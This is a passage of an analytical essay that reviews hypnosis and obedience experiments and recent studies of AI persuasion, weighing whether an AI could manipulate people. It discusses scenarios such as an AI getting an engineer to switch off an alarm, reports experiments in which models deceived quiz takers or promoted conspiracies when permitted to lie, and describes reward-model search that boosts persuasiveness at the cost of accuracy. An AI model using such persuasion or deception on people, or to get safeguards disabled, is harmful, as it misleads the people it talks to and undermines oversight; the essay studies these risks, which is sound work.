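Two early experiments seemed to support Estabrooks. In 1939 the psychologist L. W. Rowland asked four deeply hypnotized people to pick up a live rattlesnake. Three reached for it, but a pane of invisible glass stopped them. Rowland had told the fourth that the snake was a coil of rope, but this person came out of hypnosis and refused to go on. Two hypnotized people also obeyed a request to throw sulphuric acid at an assistant's face. Rowland then asked 42 people who were not hypnotized to pick up the snake, and all but one refused to go near it. In 1952 another psychologist, P. C. Young, got seven of eight hypnotized people to do similar things.

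Orne and Evans (1965), in *Social control in the psychological experiment*, pointed out that this comparison was flawed because Rowland had put strong pressure on the hypnotized people but not on the others. They therefore repeated Young's experiment at the University of Sydney and added comparison groups of six people each.

The hypnotist asked participants to pick up a venomous snake, to take a coin out of fuming nitric acid with a bare hand, and to throw the acid in an assistant's face. The experimenters protected everyone by secretly lowering a sheet of glass in front of the snake, providing a basin of soapy water for the hand, and swapping the acid for a harmless liquid before the throw. Five of the six hypnotized participants attempted all three. The sixth became so upset at the sight of a harmless lizard earlier in the test that the experimenters could not continue.

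Six other participants, who had not responded to hypnosis in at least two long sessions, only pretended to be hypnotized. One experimenter asked them to fool the other, an experienced hypnotist who did not know who was pretending. All six also attempted all three acts.

A hypnotist who knows that someone is hypnotized may speak more firmly or press harder. In Sydney the hypnotist did not know who was pretending and so could not treat the two groups differently. The groups therefore differed only in whether they were really hypnotized. Since people who were fully awake did the same things, the earlier experiments are no evidence that hypnosis compelled anyone.

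The pretenders had their own motive, since they wanted to fool an expert. To check whether this explained their behaviour, Orne and Evans tested six people who were neither hypnotized nor pretending, and acted as if they expected compliance. Five attempted both acid tasks, although two of those five refused to touch the snake. With another six people, the experimenter's manner implied that he expected them to refuse. Three reached for the snake, but only one attempted the acid tasks. University colleagues who saw the experiment but were not formally tested refused to do any of the tasks.

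In interviews afterwards, most participants said they had felt safe because responsible scientists were running the experiment. Some assumed the experimenters had removed the snake's fangs or venom. Others thought the assistant would duck, and one believed the assistant was an illusion made with mirrors. Some doubted the liquid was acid even as they put a hand in it.

Orne and Evans drew no conclusion about whether hypnosis could make someone commit a real crime. They suspected that no experiment could answer the question, because volunteers assume researchers won't let anyone get hurt. The hypnotized participants also reported feeling more passive and less concerned about consequences than they did when awake. Hypnosis may therefore make it somewhat easier to go along with a request, but groups of six are too small to measure this.

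Researchers today generally reject the idea that hypnotized people obey blindly. In a review reported by Medical Xpress (2023), psychologists at King's College London and elsewhere list this idea among the common myths about hypnosis. People under hypnosis keep control over their actions and can resist or even oppose a hypnotist's suggestions.

### Orders that outlast the session

An AI that wanted to use people as agents would need them to keep obeying after the conversation ended. The nearest equivalent in hypnosis is a posthypnotic suggestion, which the hypnotist gives during the session for the person to act on later. In *Posthypnotic Responding Away from the Hypnotic Setting* (1998), the psychologists Amanda Barnier and Kevin McConkey tested whether such a suggestion achieves more than simply asking.

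Barnier and McConkey's first experiment used only highly suggestible people. They gave some a posthypnotic suggestion to mail the experimenter a postcard every day, and politely asked the others to do the same. Those who were asked sent more postcards. In a second experiment, hypnotized people sent more postcards than people pretending to be hypnotized, but only as many as people who had never been hypnotized and had just agreed to help.

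In this experiment, unlike the one in Sydney, the comparison with pretenders indicates that the hypnotized people were probably not just putting on an act, because the pretenders sent fewer postcards than they did. But the suggestion still gave the hypnotist no more control than a request would have.

In Cosmic Pancakes' *Amanda Barnier Interview*, Barnier says she gave people 150 postcards to mail, and some kept mailing them for three months. Some of those under a posthypnotic suggestion went out in the rain because they felt unable to stop themselves, and were annoyed with her afterwards. The task felt different to the people she had asked for help as a PhD student, who kept going just as long but explained that they had promised. Feeling compelled is therefore poor evidence that someone else is in control, and the absence of that feeling is no evidence of independence.

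Posthypnotic suggestions can work when the hypnotist is not there. In a 1960s experiment, researchers told hypnotized participants, and others pretending to be hypnotized, to touch their forehead whenever they heard the word "experiment". A secretary said the word in the waiting room as they left, and again when they returned the next day. Five of the 17 hypnotized participants responded both times, and none of the pretenders did. But touching one's forehead is harmless, and the experiment did not include people who were simply asked to do it.

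A posthypnotic cue also does not trigger a response automatically. In another experiment, highly suggestible people were given an ordinary instruction to respond to one digit on a screen and a posthypnotic suggestion to respond to another. Each task interfered with the other, and the cue did not always produce the response. People evidently needed attention to carry out the suggestion, as they do for any other task they have agreed to.

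### How much does the induction add?

In *Imaginative Suggestibility and Hypnotizability*, the psychologists Irving Kirsch and Wayne Braffman argue against the idea that a hypnotic induction gives access to a hidden control system. Drawing on experiments they published in 1999, they report that people respond to suggestions almost as much without hypnosis as after an induction, and that the same people tend to respond in both cases. A person's response without hypnosis, together with their expectations, motivation and reaction time, accounted for all the measurable differences in how people responded under hypnosis.

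*Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia* (2020) puts the benefit of a hypnotic induction at around 10% and attributes it to the word "hypnosis". Zoltan Dienes, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, thinks the induction plays no role. In Sheldrake's *Interview with Professor Zoltan Dienes*, Dienes describes telling a highly suggestible student in a café that she could turn the bottle in front of her red. She said she couldn't, and then exclaimed that it had turned red.

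Kihlstrom disagrees about the size of the effect. Reanalysing data from 1961, he found that people scored 0.8 standard deviations higher after an induction. On the 12-point Harvard scale, that would mean passing one or two more suggestions, depending on how he calculated it. But he also tells a story about Estabrooks, who once meant to play a recorded induction to a volunteer, put on a record of a Swiss yodeller by mistake, left the room, and returned to find the volunteer deeply hypnotized.

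Kekecs, Csikos and colleagues (2025), in *Can Any Procedure Be Hypnosis?*, tested roughly what the yodelling story implies. Each of 46 people listened to two real inductions and two sham ones, such as a recording of white noise. The researchers described one real and one sham induction as effective hypnotic techniques, and the other two as control procedures that could not produce hypnosis. Participants then rated how deeply hypnotized they had felt, from 0 to 10.

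Participants' ratings of how deeply hypnotized they felt averaged 6.0 for a real relaxation induction when the researchers called it hypnosis and 2.8 when they called it a control. White noise labeled "hypnosis" averaged 5.4, higher than the real induction labeled as a control. The content of the recordings also mattered, though less than the label, and mainly because one of the sham inductions worked badly. Measurements of brain activity showed no clear effect of either the label or the type of induction. These results don't show what participants would have done on request.

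### What happens when the arm rises

Psychologists still disagree about why suggested actions feel involuntary. One long-standing explanation is that hypnosis puts people into an altered state of consciousness. *Remembering what did not happen* (2025) takes this view and cites brain scans that show changed connections between areas involved in attention and self-control. If this state weakened people's judgement, an AI that could produce it through text or speech would be dangerous. But to give the AI that kind of influence, the state would have to do more than change how people feel. Kihlstrom, who considers himself a state theorist, argues that hypnotic experiences are real but thinks Estabrooks spread false beliefs about the power of hypnosis to coerce.

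Other psychologists explain hypnosis by expectations and social roles. They argue that people know how a hypnotized person is supposed to behave, want to play the part well, and expect to respond. These people need not be faking, since an actor can become so absorbed in a part that it no longer feels like acting. On this explanation, an AI could influence only people who accept the role, but it might be able to create the right expectations. If many people came to believe that AI could control minds, that belief alone might make some of them respond more strongly.

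Dienes and fellow psychologist Josef Perner proposed a third explanation, the cold control theory. When people lift an arm, they normally intend to lift it and know that they intend to. According to the theory, a person responding to a suggestion still forms the intention but isn't aware of it, so the arm seems to rise by itself. The name is a pun on "HOTs", or higher-order thoughts, which are thoughts about one's own thoughts. Control is "cold" when the higher-order thought about the intention is missing or wrong.

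An experiment on reading fits this theory. People are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word "red" is printed in blue, because they can't help reading the word. The delay shrank when researchers suggested to highly suggestible people that the words were meaningless symbols. It shrank just as much when the same people deliberately imagined that the words were gibberish. People seemed to be doing much the same thing in both cases, although it felt involuntary only when they were responding to the suggestion. Kihlstrom notes that the result also fits older theories in which one part of the mind acts without the knowledge of another.

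If cold control theory is right, an AI that used suggestion would rely on the target's own intentions. It could leave people mistaken about why they acted, but it could not make them do something they did not want to do. Dienes told Sheldrake that people produce hypnotic experiences when they want to belong to a group or help an experimenter, and that nobody could hypnotize a mugger into stopping a mugging. By the same reasoning, an AI could not use hypnosis to manipulate a suspicious engineer.

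### Changing what people experience

Suggestions do strongly affect what some people experience, which can indirectly affect what they do. Barnier told Cosmic Pancakes that people in her experiments threw a cold metal ball across the room because they felt it getting hot, and that others looked into a mirror and saw a stranger. Some highly suggestible patients have had surgery with hypnosis instead of drugs to control the pain.

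A hypnotized person who throws away a ball that seems to be burning is still acting on their own wishes. An AI might try to exploit this by changing what its targets perceive rather than what they want. But the volunteers had chosen to take part in hypnosis experiments, and researchers had usually selected them for high suggestibility. Nobody has shown that such effects can be produced in people who do not want them.

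Highly suggestible people are also not necessarily gullible in general. Kihlstrom distinguishes suggestibility from other traits, such as giving in to social pressure or to leading questions, and says that not all of them are related to hypnosis. *The Japanese version of the Phenomenological Control Scale* (2025) reports that suggestibility has little or no connection with personality. The person most likely to hear imaginary music is not necessarily the one most likely to give a persuader a password.

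### Can suggestibility be raised?

Hypnosis would be more useful to an AI if the AI could make ordinary people highly suggestible. Motivation makes some difference, at least to how people behave. In the 1960s, the psychologist Theodore Barber tested student nurses twice on a suggestibility scale. Before the second test, he told one group that the experiment would be worthless if they didn't try their best, and their scores rose. Another group's supervisor told them that the hospital's doctors thought them too gullible, and their scores fell almost to zero. If a single lecture can have this effect, people who suspect manipulation may be able to stop responding.

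The psychologist Nicholas Spanos developed a programme that trained people to expect success and use their imagination. Their suggestibility scores rose, but critics found that the programme put heavy pressure on people to comply, so some may have reported experiences they did not have. Other laboratories had mixed results, and training has generally not produced large numbers of highly suggestible people. A gentler method may be to present suggestions as a test of skill. Schiltenwolf and colleagues note that people score higher on the English version of their scale, which does this, than on the hypnosis scale it comes from, mainly because people who would have scored low move towards the middle.

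Brain stimulation has produced small increases in suggestibility. In a trial published in 2024, Stanford researchers tested 80 people with low or medium suggestibility who had fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition. Half received 92 seconds of magnetic pulses to the left front part of the brain, and half received a sham treatment. Suggestibility rose more with the real treatment, but the difference was barely statistically significant and had disappeared an hour later. *Alteration of hypnotic experience following transcranial electrical stimulation* (Perri and Di Filippo, 2022) reports an increase of 15.4% in an experiment that used a weak electric current with 33 people.

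These results fit the cold control theory, according to which disrupting the front of the brain should make people less aware of their intentions. But earlier experiments gave conflicting results about which side of the brain to stimulate. An AI that can only chat with people also can't stimulate their brains.

### Obedience without hypnosis

Hypnosis research gives no sign that words can override a person's will. The participants who were not hypnotized are more concerning, because they handled acid, and mailed postcards for months, when someone they trusted simply asked them to. Orne and Evans also describe volunteers who added up rows of random numbers, tore each finished page into at least 32 pieces and started on the next. They did not know why they were doing this, but they kept going for longer than the experimenters were willing to watch. The psychologist Stanley Milgram had shown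 in 1963 that people would give someone what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experiment seemed to require it.

An AI might gain the same kind of trust. Many people already follow a chatbot's advice on health or money, and some have come to harm after long conversations with one. If an employer's approved AI system asks an engineer to switch off an alarm for a test, the engineer may assume somebody has checked that this is safe, just as the students in Sydney assumed the snake had no venom. The experimenters had taken precautions, but it is possible that nobody has checked the engineer's test.

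This kind of compliance depends on the setting. The university colleagues in Sydney who refused to touch the coin had heard much the same request as the students, but they had not signed up as participants, and nobody expected them to obey. An AI that contacts a stranger would be in a similar position to an experimenter approaching those colleagues. It would have a better chance with employees whose jobs already include following its instructions.

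## Do today's AI systems out-persuade skilled people?

Research on leaders, salespeople and hypnotists is only indirect evidence of what an AI might achieve. A more direct test is to give an AI and a human persuader the same task and measure which one persuades people more. Until about 2025, AI and humans roughly tied in these experiments. Since then, AI has beaten some highly skilled people, at least in text conversations with strangers.

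### From a tie to a lead

The clearest evidence that language models and human persuaders are about equally persuasive comes from Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*. By May 2025, they had found seven experiments that compared the two directly and met their criteria, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, the models were ahead by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even if the difference were real, a randomly chosen person persuaded by an AI would have moved further than one persuaded by a human only about 50.6% of the time.

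That average combines very different tests. Of the 12 comparisons in the seven studies, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single written message that the reader could not answer. When Hölbling and colleagues analyzed several features of the studies together, they found that AI did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation. They warn that 12 comparisons are too few for much confidence in this result.

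In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. In some debates, GPT-4 received personal information about its opponent. With this information, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time in debates where it and its opponent were not equally persuasive. Without it, GPT-4's lead was small enough to be due to chance, according to an earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024).

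The human debaters in that study had little reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, therefore offered human persuaders bonuses for success. In this experiment, the one in which AI steered people towards wrong answers, each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions. A persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer to some and the wrong answer to others.

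Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer human persuaders argued for 59.9% of the time. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. Some of those errors would have happened anyway, since people who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the answers wrong. Claude's deception lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points relative to that group, and human deception lowered it by 7.8.

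Claude's lead started at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point with each question, apparently because people learned to distrust Claude. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one went along with Claude 60.5% of the time afterward, compared with 72.6% before. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. In a follow-up experiment, the model DeepSeek v3 roughly tied with the human persuaders overall, although it was better at deceiving people.

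### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known experiment on AI persuasion had no human persuaders. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited people who believed a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it for three rounds, using evidence that addressed each person's own reasons. A control group talked with the AI about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief by about 20% on average (for example, from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale), and the effect was still present two months later. Many psychologists had expected a much smaller effect because they thought conspiracy theories met psychological needs and that evidence would therefore not change people's minds.

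In June 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about problems in the study's data. As Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had inconsistently applied their rules for excluding participants, and a coding error had added extra rows to the published data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers, and the reduction is still about 20%. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

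The effect does not seem to depend on one way of presenting the case. *Just the facts* describes an experiment in which 1,297 people each had one of eight versions of such a conversation, and most versions still produced the effect. But none of this shows that AI persuades better than a person, because the studies did not include human persuaders. A patient expert with the same evidence might do as well, although few people could answer believers in every conspiracy theory without preparation.

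### The contest with experts

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders who had strong reasons to try. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 targets. Most of the conversations were about British policy, and the rest were about giving to charity. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. In the policy conversations, they were told to rely on information. That strategy had worked best in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 language models, including some trained specifically to persuade.

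The researchers recruited five groups of human persuaders. They began with ordinary members of the public. To find naturally gifted amateurs, they ran a four-round tournament of 1,154 people and invited roughly the best tenth. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Most of them later returned for coaching and a second attempt.

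| Persuader | Preparation | Pay | Effect compared with control group (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | None | £12 an hour, and £10 for the best tenth | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | £140 an hour | 6.9 |
| 87 laypeople from the tournament | Four days' notice and about 13 tournament conversations | £24 an hour, and about £8 a conversation for success | 7.2 |
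| 56 elite debaters | Three weeks' notice, about 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | £30 an hour, and about £8.50 a conversation for success | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | £30 an hour, and about £10 a conversation for success | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to rely on information | None | 13.9 |

In every group except the ordinary laypeople, the four best persuaders also won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The debaters chose the policy issues by voting for the ones they expected to argue best.

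The AI's 13.9 points come from the first two experiments. Pooling all three policy experiments gives the AI about 12.9 points and a lead of 4.6 points over the elite debaters. On either figure, the AI was well ahead of every human group.

The coaching tool let debaters talk with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could reread their own conversations, see how much each one had persuaded the other person, and find out what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the gain could have been due to chance. People have improved at board games by studying programs that play better than they do. Two four-hour sessions may have been too short for similar progress in persuasion.

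### Did anyone beat the AI?

Even if the AI is more persuasive than people on average, a few individuals could be better than it. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments, with separate estimates for debaters before and after coaching. The highest of these 318 estimates was 9.9 points, 4.0 points below the AI. People within each group differed very little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The AI was eight of these standard deviations above the average elite debater.

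The estimates could easily miss a rare, exceptionally persuasive debater, however, because each debater held only about 18 conversations. If results varied between conversations with a standard deviation of 20 points, for example, each debater's average would have a standard error of about 4.7 points, far more than the differences between debaters. The researchers allowed for this by moving each debater's estimate towards the group's average, but that adjustment would also hide much of an exceptional debater's real advantage.

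Without the adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's. If every person had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, chance would have produced about 16. People who can beat the AI at this task must therefore be rare, though the experiment cannot rule out a few.

Similar listeners changed their views more in response to the AI than to the debaters, which also suggests that the speaker accounts for at least part of the limit on persuasion.

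### More words, more claims

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by slowing an AI down:

1. In the first experiment, an elite debater's average reply had 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI's average reply had 294 words and took less than a second.
2. The AI used the extra words to make more fact-checkable claims, which are statements that someone could look up and find true or false. It made about 37 in each conversation.
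3. In the second experiment, the researchers made some of the AI systems wait about 92 seconds and write only about 55 words. Their claims fell to about 12 per conversation.
4. The unrestricted AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the restricted AI only tied with them. The difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The restriction mostly made the AI seem less informative. Targets' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell by about half as much. Targets also found the restricted AI more humanlike.

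The number of claims also predicted the average persuasive effect of 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. It accounted for 89% of the differences between groups and was a better predictor than the number of words.

This does not prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. The full-speed AI persuaded targets more than the restricted one did, and because the researchers assigned targets at random, the restriction must have caused the difference. But the restriction changed the length of the replies, the waiting time and the number of claims all at once. Long, instant replies may leave people less time to think of objections, and people may lose interest if they wait a minute and a half for two sentences. In the comparison of 13 groups, nobody assigned persuaders at random to make more or fewer claims, so models that make many claims may also be better persuaders for other reasons. A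 cleaner test would vary the number of claims while keeping length and speed the same.

One result fits the explanation poorly. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, which implies a rise from about three to four or five. The restricted AI made about 12 but did no better than the debaters, so they must have had some other strength, such as choosing better points or answering what the target had said.

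Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might persuade people. Each claim could add a little to the effect. A longer list could also be more likely to include a claim that matters to a particular listener. If each claim had a 5% chance of mattering to that listener, a list of 12 would include at least one that did 46% of the time, and a list of 37 would do so 85% of the time. Or people may take a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case, without judging each one.

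If a longer list works because it includes the claim that matters, a future AI could become more persuasive by understanding its listener well enough to pick only that claim. If people respond to the length of the list itself, understanding them would help much less.

The benefit of writing more is also limited. The researchers related persuasive effect to the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling of the claims adds about the same amount of persuasion but also doubles the reading time. Six replies of 294 words take a typical adult more than seven minutes to read, over half of a typical 14-minute conversation. An AI that wrote twice as much would leave its target no time to reply. Volume can help an AI beat a debater, but it can't bring the AI near the top of the ladder of persuasive power.

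Other explanations for the AI's lead have less support. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's advantage in the quiz was partly linked to words of total conviction, such as "completely" and "totally", but in the contest with experts the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders did. Nor did people lose because they relied on facts instead of a more personal approach. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, the target's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and the AI beat them by 6.0 points.

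### Do people notice false claims?

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked targets whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between their answers and the share of claims that were inaccurate was only 0.05, so differences in accuracy accounted for about a quarter of 1% of the differences in suspicion.

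This is a problem for Mercier's theory that people are vigilant listeners, which predicts that they will accept good arguments and reject bad ones. In the quiz, however, people did become warier of Claude after it argued against an answer they were sure of. Vigilance seems to work when listeners know enough to catch a mistake, but few people know enough to check a dozen statistics on immigration or housing in the middle of a chat.

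*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether truth gives a persuader any advantage. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that had permission to lie and argued either for or against the theory. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

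Truth did help in some ways. Arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more large changes of mind than arguing for one, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for the conspiracy. Hearing the case against the conspiracy also greatly improved the mock social media posts people wrote afterward, while hearing the case for it had little effect. Instructing the AI to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. The accuracy of persuasive AI may therefore depend more on the companies that build it than on the people it talks to. In the contest with experts, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less so.

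### Raising money

For their donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 professional canvassers, because canvassers might be expected to do better at raising money than at debating policy. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They earned £140 an hour and could win the same prizes as before. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

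Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average amount people gave from their £1 bonus by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. More people gave after talking with the AI than with a canvasser, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

The gap of 14.7 pence is fairly certain, with a confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The estimate that the AI was about three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) also doubts that results with fractions of a pound apply to real donations. AppcoUK's donors had given about £36.50 each of their own money, whereas the experiment's participants gave from a bonus they had just received. Canvassers are also used to talking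 with people rather than typing to them. The experiment is good evidence that the AI's lead extends beyond opinion ratings, but weak evidence of how much money it could raise on a doorstep.

### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later. About 14% of the AI's effect remained (1.9 of 12.9 points), compared with about 5% of the human persuaders' effect (0.4 of 7.3), but the estimates are too uncertain to show that AI persuasion lasts longer.

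If people had changed their ratings only to please the researchers, even the small difference that remained ten months later would be hard to explain. The follow-up also does not support the idea that the AI's rapid replies produced only shallow agreement, which should have faded faster than the effect of slower human arguments.

The effect on conspiracy beliefs seems more durable, but researchers measured it for only two months. If the policy effect had faded at a steady rate for ten months, it would have halved about every 3.6 months, and two-thirds of it would have remained after two. The two results may therefore differ less than they seem to. People may also retain a specific correction, such as why a supposedly faked photograph is real, more easily than a new opinion about a policy that politicians keep arguing over.

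An effect that fades within months can still be important if the target acts at once, for example by sending money. When people act on an opinion later, the number of conversations may matter more than how persuasive each one is.

### Opponents the AI has not faced

The conditions of the contest with experts favored the AI. The targets were paid volunteers, so they had a reason to read long messages that many people would close. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply. Everyone talked with a stranger, whereas people often take advice from friends, doctors and colleagues because they know them. No salespeople, negotiators or politicians took part, and the targets had little to lose by agreeing.

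Linch gives these limits a lot of weight. Linch defines persuasion broadly, including building relationships, attracting attention and founding religions, and places current AI somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. This estimate relies more on how little influence AI seems to have had in the world than on experiments, although Linch takes seriously a covert test on Reddit in which AI accounts appeared to be very persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues asked a narrower question and have much better evidence for their answer. An AI can be more persuasive than champion debaters in text conversations about policy and still be worse than a good salesperson at most of a salesperson's job.

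Spoken conversation could change the result most. The elite debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people speak at around 150. If the AI won because it could deliver more information, debaters who could talk would close much of the gap. An AI can speak too, but no faster than its listener can follow, so it would have to win by choosing better claims rather than making more of them.

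## Does persuasiveness rise with general capability, and did it come first?

If an AI that speaks aloud has to win by choosing better claims, its persuasiveness may depend on its general capability and not just on how fast it writes. Larger language models persuade people somewhat better than smaller ones, but training and instructions aimed at persuasion have often increased persuasiveness more than greater size has. These results are relevant to Altman's forecast that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence.

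### The effect of size

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political stances. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after, as in the later contest with experts.

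The researchers measured a model's size by the computation used to train it to predict text. Grok-3, the largest, took an estimated 64,000 times as much as the smallest. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 1.59 percentage points in persuasive effect (95% interval, 1.07 to 2.13).

Companies also train their models in different ways after the text-prediction stage, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. The researchers therefore trained a range of openly available models identically to hold conversations. The gain was 1.83 points per tenfold increase among these models, but only 0.32 points among models that companies had trained by their own methods, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than the much larger GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1).

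An earlier experiment gave a reason to expect the gains from size to run out. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested single messages written by 24 models on 25,982 people. The best models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic. A model that already does both every time can't gain any more in that way. Size may keep helping for longer in conversations, which are harder because the model must also answer what the other person says.

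### Training a model to persuade

Post-training is the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. One kind, reward modelling, lets a model draw on the results of past attempts at persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used it like this:

1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which an AI had tried to persuade someone, with each person's ratings before and after.
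2. They trained a second model, the reward model, to read an unfinished conversation and predict how far the person would move.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model scored them.
4. The person saw only the reply with the highest score.

Reward modelling made the openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive. It raised the effect of a small model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added almost nothing.

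On the companies' own models, reward modelling added only 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. That would mean a smaller *s*, the spread of the messages' real effects, in the earlier formula for the gain from a search. Under the same formula, the best of 1,000 drafts should beat the average draft by about twice as much as the best of 12, so a bigger search might raise the gain of 2.3 points to 4.6. That assumes the reward model would judge unusual replies as accurately as ordinary ones, which is doubtful because it learned from ordinary ones.

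### Instructions and personal details

A simple instruction worked about as well as reward modelling. Models told to rely on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some techniques that psychologists and campaigners recommend did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. These included moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

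Personal information made little difference. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and reasons, and trained others on details such as age and party. On average this added 0.4 points, and no method added more than one. This weakens the argument that an AI could win over most people by finding the right style for each of them. The models may have used the information badly, or most people may respond similarly to the same messages.

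| Change | Gain (points) | Effect before the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Reward modelling, openly available models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Instruction to rely on information | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Ten times as much computation | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Reward modelling, companies' models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Personal information | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| Imitating successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) | 7.3 |

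The gains do not simply add up. The researchers estimated that an AI using the best combination would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who began opposed by 26.1.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also about 13 points less accurate overall than its less persuasive predecessor. Reward modelling lowered accuracy by about two points.

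With the most persuasive combination, an AI made 22.5 fact-checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A person talking with the most persuasive AI would hear roughly seven false claims and 16 true ones, compared with an average of roughly one false claim and five true ones.

The false claims were probably a by-product, not the cause, of the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among the models they trained identically, larger ones were both more accurate and more persuasive, so greater persuasiveness doesn't inevitably reduce accuracy.

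### How far does the trend go?

At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computation, raising the average effect by another 10 points, to about 21, would take about 6.3 tenfold increases. That is roughly two million times as much computation, with a 95% interval from 50,000 to two billion times. If companies quadrupled their computation every year, a two-million-fold increase would take more than ten years. An average effect of 21 points would be enough to decide many referendums but far too little to control most voters.

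This calculation could be much too conservative. Between August 2024 and March 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive without making it larger, as far as outsiders can tell. According to the trend, a gain that large would have required about 160 times as much computation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues conclude that near-term gains are more likely to come from post-training and instructions than from larger models.

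The calculation could also overestimate the gains. It assumes that a trend observed over fewer than five tenfold increases will continue for another six. Ratings also stop at 100, so if the control group averages 55, no persuader can have an effect above 45 points, and the gains must shrink before the effect reaches that limit. People's ratings may stop rising well before 100.

A new training method could break the trend. The obvious candidate is reinforcement learning, which has produced large gains in mathematics and programming. In this method, a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever succeeded. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes a small model trained this way to persuade another small model. It became more persuasive, even towards two models it had not practised on, but was still less persuasive than the leading models.

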